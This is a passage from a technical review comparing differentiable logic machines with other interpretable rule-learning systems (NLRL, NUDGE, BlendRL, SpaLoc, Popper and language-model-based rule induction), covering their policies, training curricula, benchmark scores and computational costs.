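The random choice can affect the result when the marked moves are not equally good. For sorting short lists, Zimmer and colleagues give the rule

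Swap(x, y) ← GreaterValue(x, y) ∧ SmallerIndex(x, y),

which allows any swap of two numbers that are in the wrong order. In the list 3, 2, 1, all three possible swaps satisfy it. Swapping 3 and 1 sorts the list at once, but starting with either of the other swaps takes three swaps in total. The agent therefore needs 2.3 swaps on average, although one would be enough. A longer rule could avoid this by finding the first position with a smaller number after it, and swapping in the smallest of those later numbers.

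In a task called On, the agent has to put one particular block on another. After simplification, the DLM's program is

Move(x, y) ← (OnGoal(x, y) ∨ IsFloor(y)) ∧ ¬On(x, y) ∧ Top(x).

OnGoal(x, y) means the task is to put x on y, and Top(x) means nothing rests on x. The rule moves a clear block to the floor or to its goal, unless the block is already there. Suppose blocks a, b, c and d are stacked from bottom to top, and the goal is to put a on b. The rule moves d, c and b to the floor and then a onto b. This takes four moves, the fewest possible, and the rule allows only one move at each step.

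The rule does not check that the goal block is clear. If a is clear but c stands on b, the rule marks the impossible move of a onto b as well as the useful move of c to the floor. An impossible move changes nothing and wastes a step. The five test arrangements, taken from *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Luo, 2019), could not reveal this fault because a always starts at the bottom of a single tower. By the time a is clear, every other block is on the floor.

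### What the DLM learns from rewards alone

During training, the agent attempts the task many times and raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected. A second network, the critic, estimates that expected reward. The critic is hard to read, but the agent needs it only during training, so it does not make the final program less readable. Zimmer and colleagues found that the critic greatly sped up learning for both the DLM and the NLM.

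The table shows the average reward of each system's best training run. NLRL is Jiang and Luo's system, which adapts ∂ILP to reinforcement learning. Zimmer and colleagues trained the soft DLM without pushing it towards a readable program. In Unstack the agent puts all the blocks on the floor, in Stack it builds a single tower, and in Blocksworld it copies a target arrangement.

| Task | NLRL | NLM | Soft DLM | Readable DLM |
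|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstack | 0.914 | 0.920 | 0.920 | 0.920 |
| Stack | 0.877 | 0.920 | 0.920 | 0.920 |
| On | 0.885 | 0.896 | 0.896 | 0.896 |
| Sorting, 10 numbers | 0.866 | 0.939 | 0.939 | 0.939 |
| Sorting, 50 numbers | out of memory | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.559 |
| Path, 10 nodes | out of memory | 0.970 | 0.970 | none |
| Path, 50 nodes | out of memory | 0.970 | 0.970 | none |
| Blocksworld, 10 blocks | out of memory | 0.888 | 0.904 | none |
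| Blocksworld, 50 blocks | out of memory | 0.153 | 0.159 | none |

On the first three tasks, the agent gets 1 point for finishing and loses 0.02 for each move. The DLM's scores on these tasks are the highest possible averages for the five test arrangements. The other scores are consistent with a penalty of 0.01 for every move before the last, so 0.970 on Path corresponds to reaching the goal by the shortest route, which takes four steps.

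Making the policy readable therefore did not reduce the reward on the first four tasks. On Path and Blocksworld, Zimmer and colleagues could not extract a working readable policy from a DLM trained in this way, although the soft DLM did as well as the NLM or slightly better.

The DLM paper's abstract reports that the DLM, when it need not be readable, achieves up to 3.9% higher reward than other unreadable systems. That figure matches the relative difference between scores of 0.159 and 0.153 on the larger Blocksworld problems. Their standard deviations are 0.11 and 0.04, so the difference is weak evidence of an advantage.

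### The conflict with curriculum learning

An agent that starts with a large problem may never earn the reward, and then it has nothing to learn from. *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025) reports that standard methods generally fail on planning tasks without a carefully designed curriculum, because random exploration almost never reaches the goal.

Zimmer and colleagues used a curriculum for Sorting, Path and Blocksworld that started with small problems and moved to larger ones once the agent solved all 100 test problems. The Path lessons went from 3 to 10 nodes, and the Blocksworld lessons from 2 to 12 blocks.

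Hardening the network after an early lesson can lock in a rule that works only for small problems. With three nodes, the goal is never more than two steps away, so an agent can solve every such problem by moving to the goal if it is adjacent, and otherwise to a neighbour of the goal. When the goal is four steps away, this rule marks no move. Further training can hardly repair it, because the slots have already settled.

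Zimmer and colleagues therefore lowered the temperature and noise only in the last lesson. By then, the network had solved the earlier lessons with blends of predicates, which the researchers found hard to turn into a single program. The low temperature of the action softmax probably makes the conversion harder. If one move has the value 0.60 and another 0.57, the agent is 20 times as likely to choose the first, so a soft network can rank moves by tiny differences that hardening removes.

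The conflict does not always prevent success, since the DLM learned a readable policy for Sorting with a curriculum. Path may be harder because its rule has to compare distances. The handwritten policy that Zimmer and colleagues give for Path doesn't compare them, and allows a step to any neighbour from which the goal is reachable. Because the edges work in both directions, the agent can always step back. If the goal is reachable at all, every neighbour therefore qualifies and the agent wanders at random.

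### Building a program in stages

Incremental training avoids having to learn a long program all at once:

1. Train a DLM and harden it.
2. Extract its program and test it on the task.
3. If the program is not good enough, add its invented predicates to the input facts.
4. Train a new DLM with these extra inputs, and repeat.

An unsuccessful program can still contain useful parts. On Path, for example, it might define "within two steps of the goal", which the next network could use to define "within four steps". Stacking networks also allows longer chains of rules, because each new network starts from the results of the previous ones.

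Zimmer and colleagues trained DLM policies with rewards and with imitation. In imitation learning, the DLM learns to choose the same actions as a teacher policy. Each step of the teacher's demonstrations provides a correct action, so the agent does not have to find the reward by chance. It also does not need a curriculum, and all the Blocksworld demonstrations used seven blocks.

| Task | Readable DLM, rewards in stages | Readable DLM, imitation in stages |
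|---|---|---|
| Path, 10 nodes | 0.319 | 0.970 |
| Path, 50 nodes | 0.004 | 0.970 |
| Blocksworld, 10 blocks | none | 0.894 |
| Blocksworld, 50 blocks | none | 0.230 |

Zimmer and colleagues also claim in the abstract that a DLM required to be readable can solve harder reinforcement learning problems than other readable methods can, "e.g., Sorting, Path". Their results support this for Sorting. For Path, the policy trained on rewards was poor with 10 nodes and received almost no reward with 50. The claim holds for Path only if imitating a successful policy counts as solving the problem, and imitation requires something else to solve it first. Zimmer and colleagues are more cautious in the main text, where they acknowledge that training on rewards did not fully solve Path.

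The imitation results still show that the DLM can represent good policies for both tasks, so the difficulty is finding them. On 50 blocks, the readable policy earned a higher reward than the NLM, 0.230 compared with 0.153. If both completed every problem, the readable policy took about 78 moves and the NLM about 86. Zimmer and colleagues suggest that requiring a readable program helped the policy generalize. They may be right, but the readable policy also had a teacher and a stack of four eight-layer networks, while the soft DLM had only eight layers, and the comparison does not separate these effects.

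It is also unclear how readable the Blocksworld program is. Zimmer and colleagues do not print it, but they print a human expert's program with 23 rules. The expert's program moves a block straight to its final place if that place is ready, and otherwise puts a misplaced block on the floor. A program learned by four stacked networks could be much longer, and finding such a strategy in it could take a lot of work.

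### What other systems need in advance

Several other systems learn rules for choosing actions, most of them with more help. *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) introduced NUDGE, which uses a trained neural network to find promising rules. *BlendRL* (Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) combined rules with a neural network that takes the screen as input. *Neural DNF-MT* (Baugh, Dickens and Russo, 2025) trained a network of soft ANDs and ORs without templates or a list of candidate rules.

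| System | Given in advance | Not explained by the rules |
|---|---|---|
| DLM, rewards | predicates that describe the state, and lessons for harder tasks | the choice among marked moves |
| DLM, imitation | predicates and a working policy | the choice among marked moves |
| NLRL | predicates and rule templates | random moves when the rules give low values |
| NUDGE | predicates, detected objects and a trained neural policy | how the system calculates predicates such as "close by" |
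| Neural DNF-MT | true-or-false inputs, or a trainable network that produces them | how that network processes complex inputs |
| BlendRL | detected objects, and predicates and rules written by a language model | the neural network's actions |

NLRL encourages definite rules by how it chooses actions. If the moves' values add up to less than 1, it spreads the remaining probability evenly over all the moves. If there are 25 possible moves and only one has a value above 0, a value of 0.9 gives that move a probability of 0.904, so the agent wastes some turns on random moves. Raising the rule's weight towards 1 removes these random moves. Jiang and Luo found that ordinary rescaling, which would choose the same move with certainty even at a value of 0.01, led to policies that were harder to interpret.

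The weights in NLRL's Stack program were still only 0.90 to 0.97, and the tests used the weighted policy, not a hardened one. Trained on four blocks, NLRL scored 0.868 out of a possible 0.880 on Unstack with seven. An ordinary neural network was perfect on the training arrangement but failed every time with five or more blocks. That network received a grid of block positions, so the comparison is weak evidence about networks with relational structure, such as the NLM.

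NLRL's Stack program moves clear blocks from the floor onto a tower at least two blocks high. Jiang and Luo point out that it gives no guidance when every block is on the floor, or when no block on the floor is clear. One of these conditions holds at the start of each of the five tests, so the agent has to begin with a random move. Zimmer and colleagues print the same program, with different predicate names, as one the DLM found. But their DLM received the highest possible reward on Stack every time, which a program that begins at random could not do reliably. Either the agent's tie-breaking happened to favour useful moves, or a different program produced the score.

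### Rules whose weights matter

NUDGE starts with simple rules for each action and adds one condition at a time. It keeps the rules that agree best with a trained neural policy and then learns their weights from rewards. The search avoids generating every rule that fits a template, but the user has to train a successful policy first.

Delfosse and colleagues also tested the rules with every weight set to 1. In Loot, a game about collecting keys and opening matching chests, the score fell from 5.66 to 0.51, compared with 0.57 for a random player. The text of the rules alone therefore describes this policy poorly, and a reader also has to work out how the weights combine.

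The weighted rules carried over to modified games. When the chests had new colours, NUDGE scored 5.63 without further training, while the neural policy scored 0.83. Another game was changed so that the player had to eat fish of one colour instead of smaller fish. With one condition in its rules edited, NUDGE scored 3.26, compared with −0.37 for the neural policy. The second comparison shows that the rules are easy to edit, but it is not a fair test of generalization, because the neural policy had no information about the new goal.

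### Hardening a policy without templates

After training, Baugh and colleagues remove unnecessary connections and replace each remaining weight with −6, 0 or 6, which turns the network into a written program. In one task, an agent had to pass through three doors in a corridor. Of 32 training runs, 26 produced a successful network, and 25 of those became readable programs that finished the task in the fewest possible steps.

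The remaining network failed because hardening ignored the relative sizes of its weights. One of its units combined three conditions with weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33, and hardening made the three weights equal. This turned a "false" output into "true", so the program selected two actions at once.

For tasks in which random behaviour is useful, the method prints the probability of each action, which a DLM program leaves out. One program, for an agent that cannot tell two places apart, chooses left with probability 0.581 and right with probability 0.419. Extraction still changed some policies. In blackjack, the share of games won fell from 42.17% to 40.79%.

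On Taxi, where the agent has to pick up a passenger and drive to a hotel, Baugh and colleagues could not train their model directly, so they had it imitate an ordinary neural network. The DLM needed the same remedy on Path and Blocksworld. The printed rules refer to particular positions or observations rather than using variables for objects, so they do not generalize to more objects in the way the DLM does.

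### Leaving part of the policy unreadable

BlendRL has the language model GPT-4o write the predicates and rules, and training adjusts the weights. A neural network handles quick reactions, and other rules set how much influence it has. In the video game Kangaroo, for example, its influence increases when a monkey is close.

Shindo and colleagues compared the systems on three Atari games, on a scale where a human player scores 100:

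| Game | NLRL | NUDGE | BlendRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 111.2 | 112.1 | 474.4 |
| Seaquest | −3.3 | −3.6 | 94.7 |
| Donkey Kong | 0.4 | 1.7 | 48.4 |

The policy behind this large improvement is only partly readable. Shindo and colleagues deliberately did not tell GPT-4o that the player can punch monkeys, shoot enemies or jump over barrels, so the neural network had to learn these skills. A reader can see when the network is likely to take over, but not which actions it will then choose.

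### Recent work on demonstrations and rewards

Some of the newest methods also start from behaviour that already works. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* translates a trained policy into Prolog, and *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) learns from demonstrations. The second method works backwards from the goal, records what had to be true before each action, and then replaces the names of objects with variables. Rules for steps closer to the goal have higher priority, so the readable policy determines part of the choice between actions. The method mainly suits tasks whose goals have parts that an agent can achieve in any order. *GRAIL* (2026) keeps weighted rules like those of NUDGE but aims for the agent to learn what the predicates mean.

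Another approach, hindsight experience replay, turns failed attempts into examples of success by treating something the agent did achieve as if it had been the goal. Zimmer and colleagues named this as a possible next step for the DLM. *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* compares ways of describing these substitute goals. On a planning task called Reward, agents solved no problems when the whole final state served as the goal, 72 when the goals were sets of individual facts, and 58 when they were descriptions with variables. Such goals could reduce a DLM's need for a curriculum, but training would still have to select one predicate per slot.

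## What readable rules cost in parameters, time and memory

A DLM has about twice as many weights as an NLM of the same size, and it took 20% to 28% longer to train on the two tasks that Zimmer and colleagues timed. But the program extracted from the DLM ran faster than the NLM and used far less memory. The program and the NLM both still need much more time and memory as the number of objects grows. On some tasks, a symbolic search or a language model can find a readable rule without any new network.

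### How the cost grows

Dong and colleagues and Zimmer and colleagues give these growth formulas:

| | Adjustable parameters | Work to process one scene |
|---|---|---|
| NLM | D·C² | m^B·D·C² |
| DLM | D·s·C² | m^B·D·s·C² |
| Extracted program | none | m^B·G |

- m is the number of objects in the scene.
- B is the breadth and D is the depth.
- C is the number of predicates that each layer produces for each arity.
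- s is the number of slots in a DLM unit, usually two.
- G is the number of predicates left in the extracted program.

The C² appears because each of the C new predicates has a number of inputs proportional to C. A DLM unit weights these inputs once per slot, which adds the factor s. The factor m^B is roughly the number of ordered choices of B objects, and the network repeats its calculation for each choice. The formulas leave out constant factors and treat B as small, but a larger breadth also adds weights, because a predicate with r arguments has r! argument orders.

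As an example, take a layer that computes eight predicates over pairs of objects from 64 inputs, ignoring the constants. The number of weights depends on what each weight refers to:

| Each weight refers to | Two conditions per rule | Three conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|
| an input of a perceptron (NLM) | 512 | 512 |
| a predicate in one slot (DLM) | 1,024 | 1,536 |
| a complete combination of predicates | 16,128 | 333,312 |

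The NLM needs 64 × 8 weights however many conditions its rule has, while the DLM needs 64 × 8 for each slot. The last row multiplies the number of ways to choose two or three of the 64 inputs (2,016 and 41,664) by eight. Zimmer and colleagues calculate that ∂ILP would need a weight for each such combination and output to express the same rules as a DLM.

The weights take little memory. At four bytes each, even 333,312 of them need 1.3 MB. The tables of truth values take much more, and a system that weights complete combinations also has to compute one for each combination. For 100 people, 41,664 tables over pairs contain about 417 million values, or 1.7 GB.

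### The price in training

Zimmer and colleagues measured training costs on two tasks: finding grandparents in families of 20 people and finding nodes with exactly two outgoing edges (2-OutDegree) in graphs of 10 nodes.

| System | Grandparent | 2-OutDegree |
|---|---|---|
| NLM | 1,357 s, 70 MB | 2,522 s, 844 MB |
| DLM | 1,629 s, 382 MB | 3,238 s, 1,372 MB |
| dNL-ILP | 201 s, 30 MB | 966 s, 22 MB |

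The DLM took 27 minutes on the first task, compared with 23 for the NLM, and 54 minutes on the second, compared with 42. It used 5.5 times as much memory as the NLM on the first task and 1.6 times as much on the second. The extra time and memory are modest for a single run, but they are needed again for every unsuccessful seed and every extra stage of a difficult policy.

dNL-ILP trained eight times faster than the DLM on grandparents, but it never solved 2-OutDegree, so its low cost there has little value.

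### The saving after extraction

For testing, Zimmer and colleagues replaced the DLM with its extracted program but kept the complete NLM.

| Task and size | NLM | Extracted DLM program |
|---|---|---|
| Grandparent, 50 people | 7 s, 820 MB | 3 s, 124 MB |
| Grandparent, 100 people | 17 s, 6,093 MB | 10 s, 1,002 MB |
| Grandparent, 130 people | out of memory | 19 s, 2,161 MB |
| 2-OutDegree, 10 nodes | 6 s, 844 MB | 2 s, 40 MB |
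| 2-OutDegree, 15 nodes | 9 s, 4,342 MB | 3 s, 254 MB |
| 2-OutDegree, 35 nodes | out of memory | 33 s, 6,666 MB |

During training, the DLM in the example above multiplies 1,024 weights by truth values for every pair of objects. After hardening, the same eight units look up at most 16 values. Extraction then deletes most of the units, and the printed grandparent program has seven rules.

The program also uses true-or-false values, which usually take one byte each instead of four. This could explain a fourfold saving in memory. The measured saving was sixfold for 100 people and seventeenfold for 15 nodes, so deleting unused predicates probably contributed a good deal too.

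Enough runs of the program can make up for its extra training time. With 100 people, the program saves 7 seconds per test run, so it takes about 39 runs to make up for the additional 272 seconds of training. On 2-OutDegree with 15 nodes, it takes about 119 runs.

dNL-ILP shows that a readable rule is not automatically fast. At 100 people, its grandparent rule took 464 seconds, compared with 10 for the DLM program, although it used only a third as much memory as the NLM.

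### How far to trust the comparison

These figures cover two tasks and come from the laboratory that designed the DLM. The graphics card, a GTX 1080 Ti, dates from 2017, so the times and memory limits would be different on current hardware.

Comparing an extracted program with a complete network also mixes the effect of readability with the effect of removing unused parts. The program is smaller because extraction removed those parts, but pruning could also remove unneeded calculations from an NLM without making it readable.

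The NLM's memory figures may also be higher than necessary. It used the same amount of memory in testing as in training, 70 MB for 20 people and 844 MB for 10 nodes. During testing, a network can normally discard the intermediate values that it needed for gradient descent.

Measurements from another laboratory support this suspicion. *Sparse and Local Networks for Hypergraph Reasoning* (Xiao, Kaelbling and colleagues, 2023) reports that an NLM used 3,846 MB to identify uncles in families of 200 people. That is less than the 6,093 MB that Zimmer and colleagues measured for 100 people, even though a family of 200 has eight times as many triples. The two experiments differed in task, software and perhaps the number of families processed at once. Such differences can evidently affect memory use more than the sixfold advantage of the extracted program does.

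### The cost that extraction leaves

The factor m^B remains after extraction. Doubling the family from 50 to 100 people raised the program's memory use from 124 to 1,002 MB, almost exactly the eightfold increase expected at breadth 3. On 2-OutDegree, which needs breadth 4, doubling the graph from 15 to 30 nodes raised memory use from 254 to 3,594 MB, a fourteenfold increase that is close to the expected sixteenfold.

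Memory grows roughly as the number of objects raised to the power of the breadth, so a large saving in memory allows only a small increase in the number of objects. Cutting memory use to a sixth makes room for about 1.8 times as many objects at breadth 3, and cutting it to a seventeenth makes room for about twice as many at breadth 4. Dong and colleagues advise keeping the number of objects small, such as below 1,000. With 1,000 objects, a single predicate of arity 3 has about a billion entries and takes about 4 GB at four bytes per entry.

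Most of those entries are zero. In a family of 100, each person has at most two parents and four grandparents, so at most 400 chains lead from a person through a parent to a grandparent, while a full table of possible chains has a million entries. A database or a Prolog system can run the three simplified grandparent rules directly, following only the recorded links. Zimmer and colleagues ran their programs on full Boolean tables, so their measurements leave out this advantage of a written rule.

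### Sparse relational networks

Xiao and colleagues applied the same idea to the NLM itself. Their system, SpaLoc, stores only the nonzero entries of each table, as a list of object tuples and their values. Expansion, permutation and reduction work on these lists, and reduction takes only the maximum.

A trained layer could still fill its tables with small nonzero values. SpaLoc therefore adds a gate to each layer, which gives every tuple an importance score between 0 and 1. After training, the system drops tuples that score below 0.05. To encourage low scores, training adds a penalty for each list of scores x₁, …, xₙ:

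(x₁ + … + xₙ)² / (x₁² + … + xₙ²)

Four scores of 1 have a penalty of 4, and so do four scores of 0.5. One score of 1 and three of 0 have a penalty of 1. Shrinking all the scores by the same factor therefore doesn't lower the penalty, so the network has to reduce it by keeping high scores for some tuples and lowering the rest.

Training still begins with nearly full tables, so SpaLoc trains on small samples of a large family or graph. It builds each sample by starting with a few people and repeatedly adding their relatives. A sample may leave out the person who links two relatives, which would make the correct answer impossible to derive. SpaLoc therefore multiplies each label by the share of connecting paths that the sample contains. If only one of two paths remains, a label of 1 becomes 0.5.

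SpaLoc learned from families of 2,000 people by training on samples of 20. The ordinary NLM ran out of memory on families of that size on a 24 GB graphics card. In tests on families of 100, SpaLoc scored 98% on "has a sister" and 100% on the other four family tasks from the NLM paper. Choosing the 20 people at random reduced accuracy on the grandparent task to 0% with families of 2,000, because a random sample rarely contains a complete chain of relatives.

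In use, SpaLoc's memory grew roughly with the square of the number of people instead of the cube. On the uncle task with 200 people, it needed 214 MB instead of 3,846 MB. SpaLoc keeps the NLM's perceptrons, so this eighteenfold reduction came without any readable rules.

SpaLoc also ran on knowledge graphs with more than 10,000 entities. On 12 datasets that test whether a proposed fact is true, it scored between 96.6% and 100% on a measure that combines precision and recall. DRUM, whose rules a user can at least partly read, scored between 60% and 88%. However, SpaLoc scored close to zero when it had to rank the correct fact above every possible alternative. Xiao and colleagues also expect difficulties with long chains of inference, such as finding a fifth cousin, and with relations with very many arguments.

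Negated predicates would also be a problem for a sparse DLM, because negating a table that is almost all zeros produces one that is almost all ones. The DLM would need to store these tables by listing only their exceptions.

Other systems use graphs instead of tables. The system in *Learning Differentiable Logic Programs for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2023) passes messages only between facts that a rule connects, which saves memory compared with the full tables of ∂ILP. Sparse tables were not enough for this kind of reasoner because they do not support some operations it uses repeatedly. *GLIDR* (2025) also uses message passing and learns rules with branches and cycles for knowledge graphs, so systems can scale up without giving up readable rules. *Implementing Tensor Logic* (2026) reports experiments with 14,000 entities, but with fixed relations. It leaves learning the structure of relations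 to future work and predicts that graphs with millions of entities will require sparse storage.

### Searching for the program directly

*Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020) introduced Popper, an ILP system that produces a written program without training a network. Popper generates a candidate program, tests it on the examples, and uses each failure to rule out others. In the blocks scene, "x is moveable if it is not the floor" wrongly covers block v. Every more general program also covers v, so Popper skips those. "x rests on something that itself rests on something" misses block w, and every more specific program also misses it, so Popper skips those too. Popper can find the shortest suitable program and learn rules that refer to themselves, which a DLM cannot.

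Benterki, Vain and colleagues (2026), in *ALBI*, ran Popper on 30 tasks from its own collection, including list processing, game rules and spatial puzzles. Popper solved all of them, taking an average of 81.8 seconds each. That is about a twentieth of the DLM's training time on grandparents, although the tasks and hardware were different. One puzzle took 1,186 seconds, close to the limit of 1,200.

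Benterki and colleagues counted a task as solved if the program fitted all the given examples, which is a weaker standard than the DLM's scores on new and often larger scenes. One task, to work out which data a computer program's variables can refer to, had no negative examples. Popper's solution relied on coincidences in the background facts, and Benterki and colleagues expect it to fail on larger programs.

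Popper's speed depends on the user, who limits the number of rules, conditions and variables and specifies what type of object each predicate accepts. Suitable restrictions can greatly shorten the search. In the experiments of *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (2025), a system with rule templates usually finished within 10 seconds, while ILASP, which had no templates, did not finish within five minutes. *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures* found that letting Popper invent predicates slowed it on some tasks that did not need them.

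Mislabelled examples are another difficulty. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) tested a version of Popper that tolerates them. On one simple list task, its learning time rose from 2 seconds with correct labels to 79 seconds when 5% were wrong. Gradient descent can average over such errors, and Sharifi, Wei and Fallah (2026) report in *ANDRE* that their differentiable rule learner copes well with moderate noise. Zimmer and colleagues trained the DLM on correctly labelled data, so their experiments do not show whether it shares this advantage.

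The DLM paper also does not compare the DLM with symbolic systems, on the grounds that they often rely on templates carefully designed for each task, which makes a fair comparison difficult. It cites an earlier finding that traditional methods are superior only when the dataset is small and free of errors. The family and graph tasks are free of errors, and a user can make the dataset as small as they like, so Popper would be a reasonable first choice for the simpler tasks.

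### Asking a language model for the rule

ALBI, the system that Benterki and colleagues designed, replaces Popper's search with a language model. The model receives the background facts and examples and proposes three programs at a time. Prolog tests them, and the model receives a description of any errors before it tries again. All three language models solved all 30 tasks, usually on the first attempt:

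| System | Average rounds | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Popper | 6.8 | 81.8 s |
| ALBI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.7 | 333.6 s |
| ALBI with Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5 | 397.7 s |
| ALBI with GPT 5.4 Pro | 1.4 | 1,631.9 s |

The programs were about as short as Popper's, with fewer than three rules on average. ALBI needs less preparation, because the user has to name the allowed predicates but not limit the program's size. But it requires a language model and error-free examples.

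A language model might guess a rule from a predicate name such as "parent", so Benterki and colleagues repeated the tests with meaningless names. The models still solved every task, but needed 1.4 to 1.7 times as many rounds. Some of these public tasks may also have been in the models' training data, and renaming the predicates does not completely rule that out.

Checking rules against examples is still a weak safeguard. On the task without negative examples, Gemini produced the textbook rules, but GPT 5.4 Pro shortened a correct rule into an incorrect one that still passed the test.

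Asking a language model for a rule is different from asking it to apply one. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Deep Relational Reasoning?* (So, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested models by giving them the facts about a family and asking for a complete table of who is whose grandson. DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, had an F1 score of 0.921 for families of 20 people and 0 for families of 40. The researchers attribute the 0 mainly to limits on answer length, because the larger table has 1,600 entries and an incomplete one scored 0. A computer can apply a one-line grandson rule to a family of any size.

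The two approaches can also work together. In *Reason Popper-ly* (2026), Popper learns a table of how relations combine. An entry could be that a parent's mother is a grandmother. The system then uses this table to check a language model's reasoning step by step.

### What each method requires

| Method | Measured learning time | What the user provides |
|---|---|---|
| DLM | 1,629 s and 3,238 s on two tasks | depth, breadth, many labelled scenes and a graphics card |
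| Popper | 81.8 s on average over 30 other tasks | limits on program size, types for the predicates and error-free examples |
| ALBI | 333.6 to 1,631.9 s on average over the same 30 tasks | allowed predicates, error-free examples and access to a language model |

The proofs by Hara and Watanabe show that reading a network whose units are not logical operators can take a lot of time and memory. Hara and Watanabe allowed each extraction up to 30 minutes and 6 GB of memory, and 34 of 294 intermediate checks reached a resource limit. One formula, for nodes next to a red node, had 355,428 characters before simplification reduced it to a short rule. In a DLM, extraction only requires picking the largest weight in each slot, so most of the time and memory needed for readability is used in training.

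No one appears to have run Popper, a language model and a DLM on the same family and graph tasks with the same checks. Judging by the existing figures, Popper or a language model is the better first choice for a short rule and clean data. A DLM is easier to justify when the inputs are uncertain values from another neural network, such as an image classifier, because gradient descent can train both networks together. Even then, computing AND by multiplication may be a weakness because, as Sharifi and colleagues point out, products of uncertain values shrink quickly.
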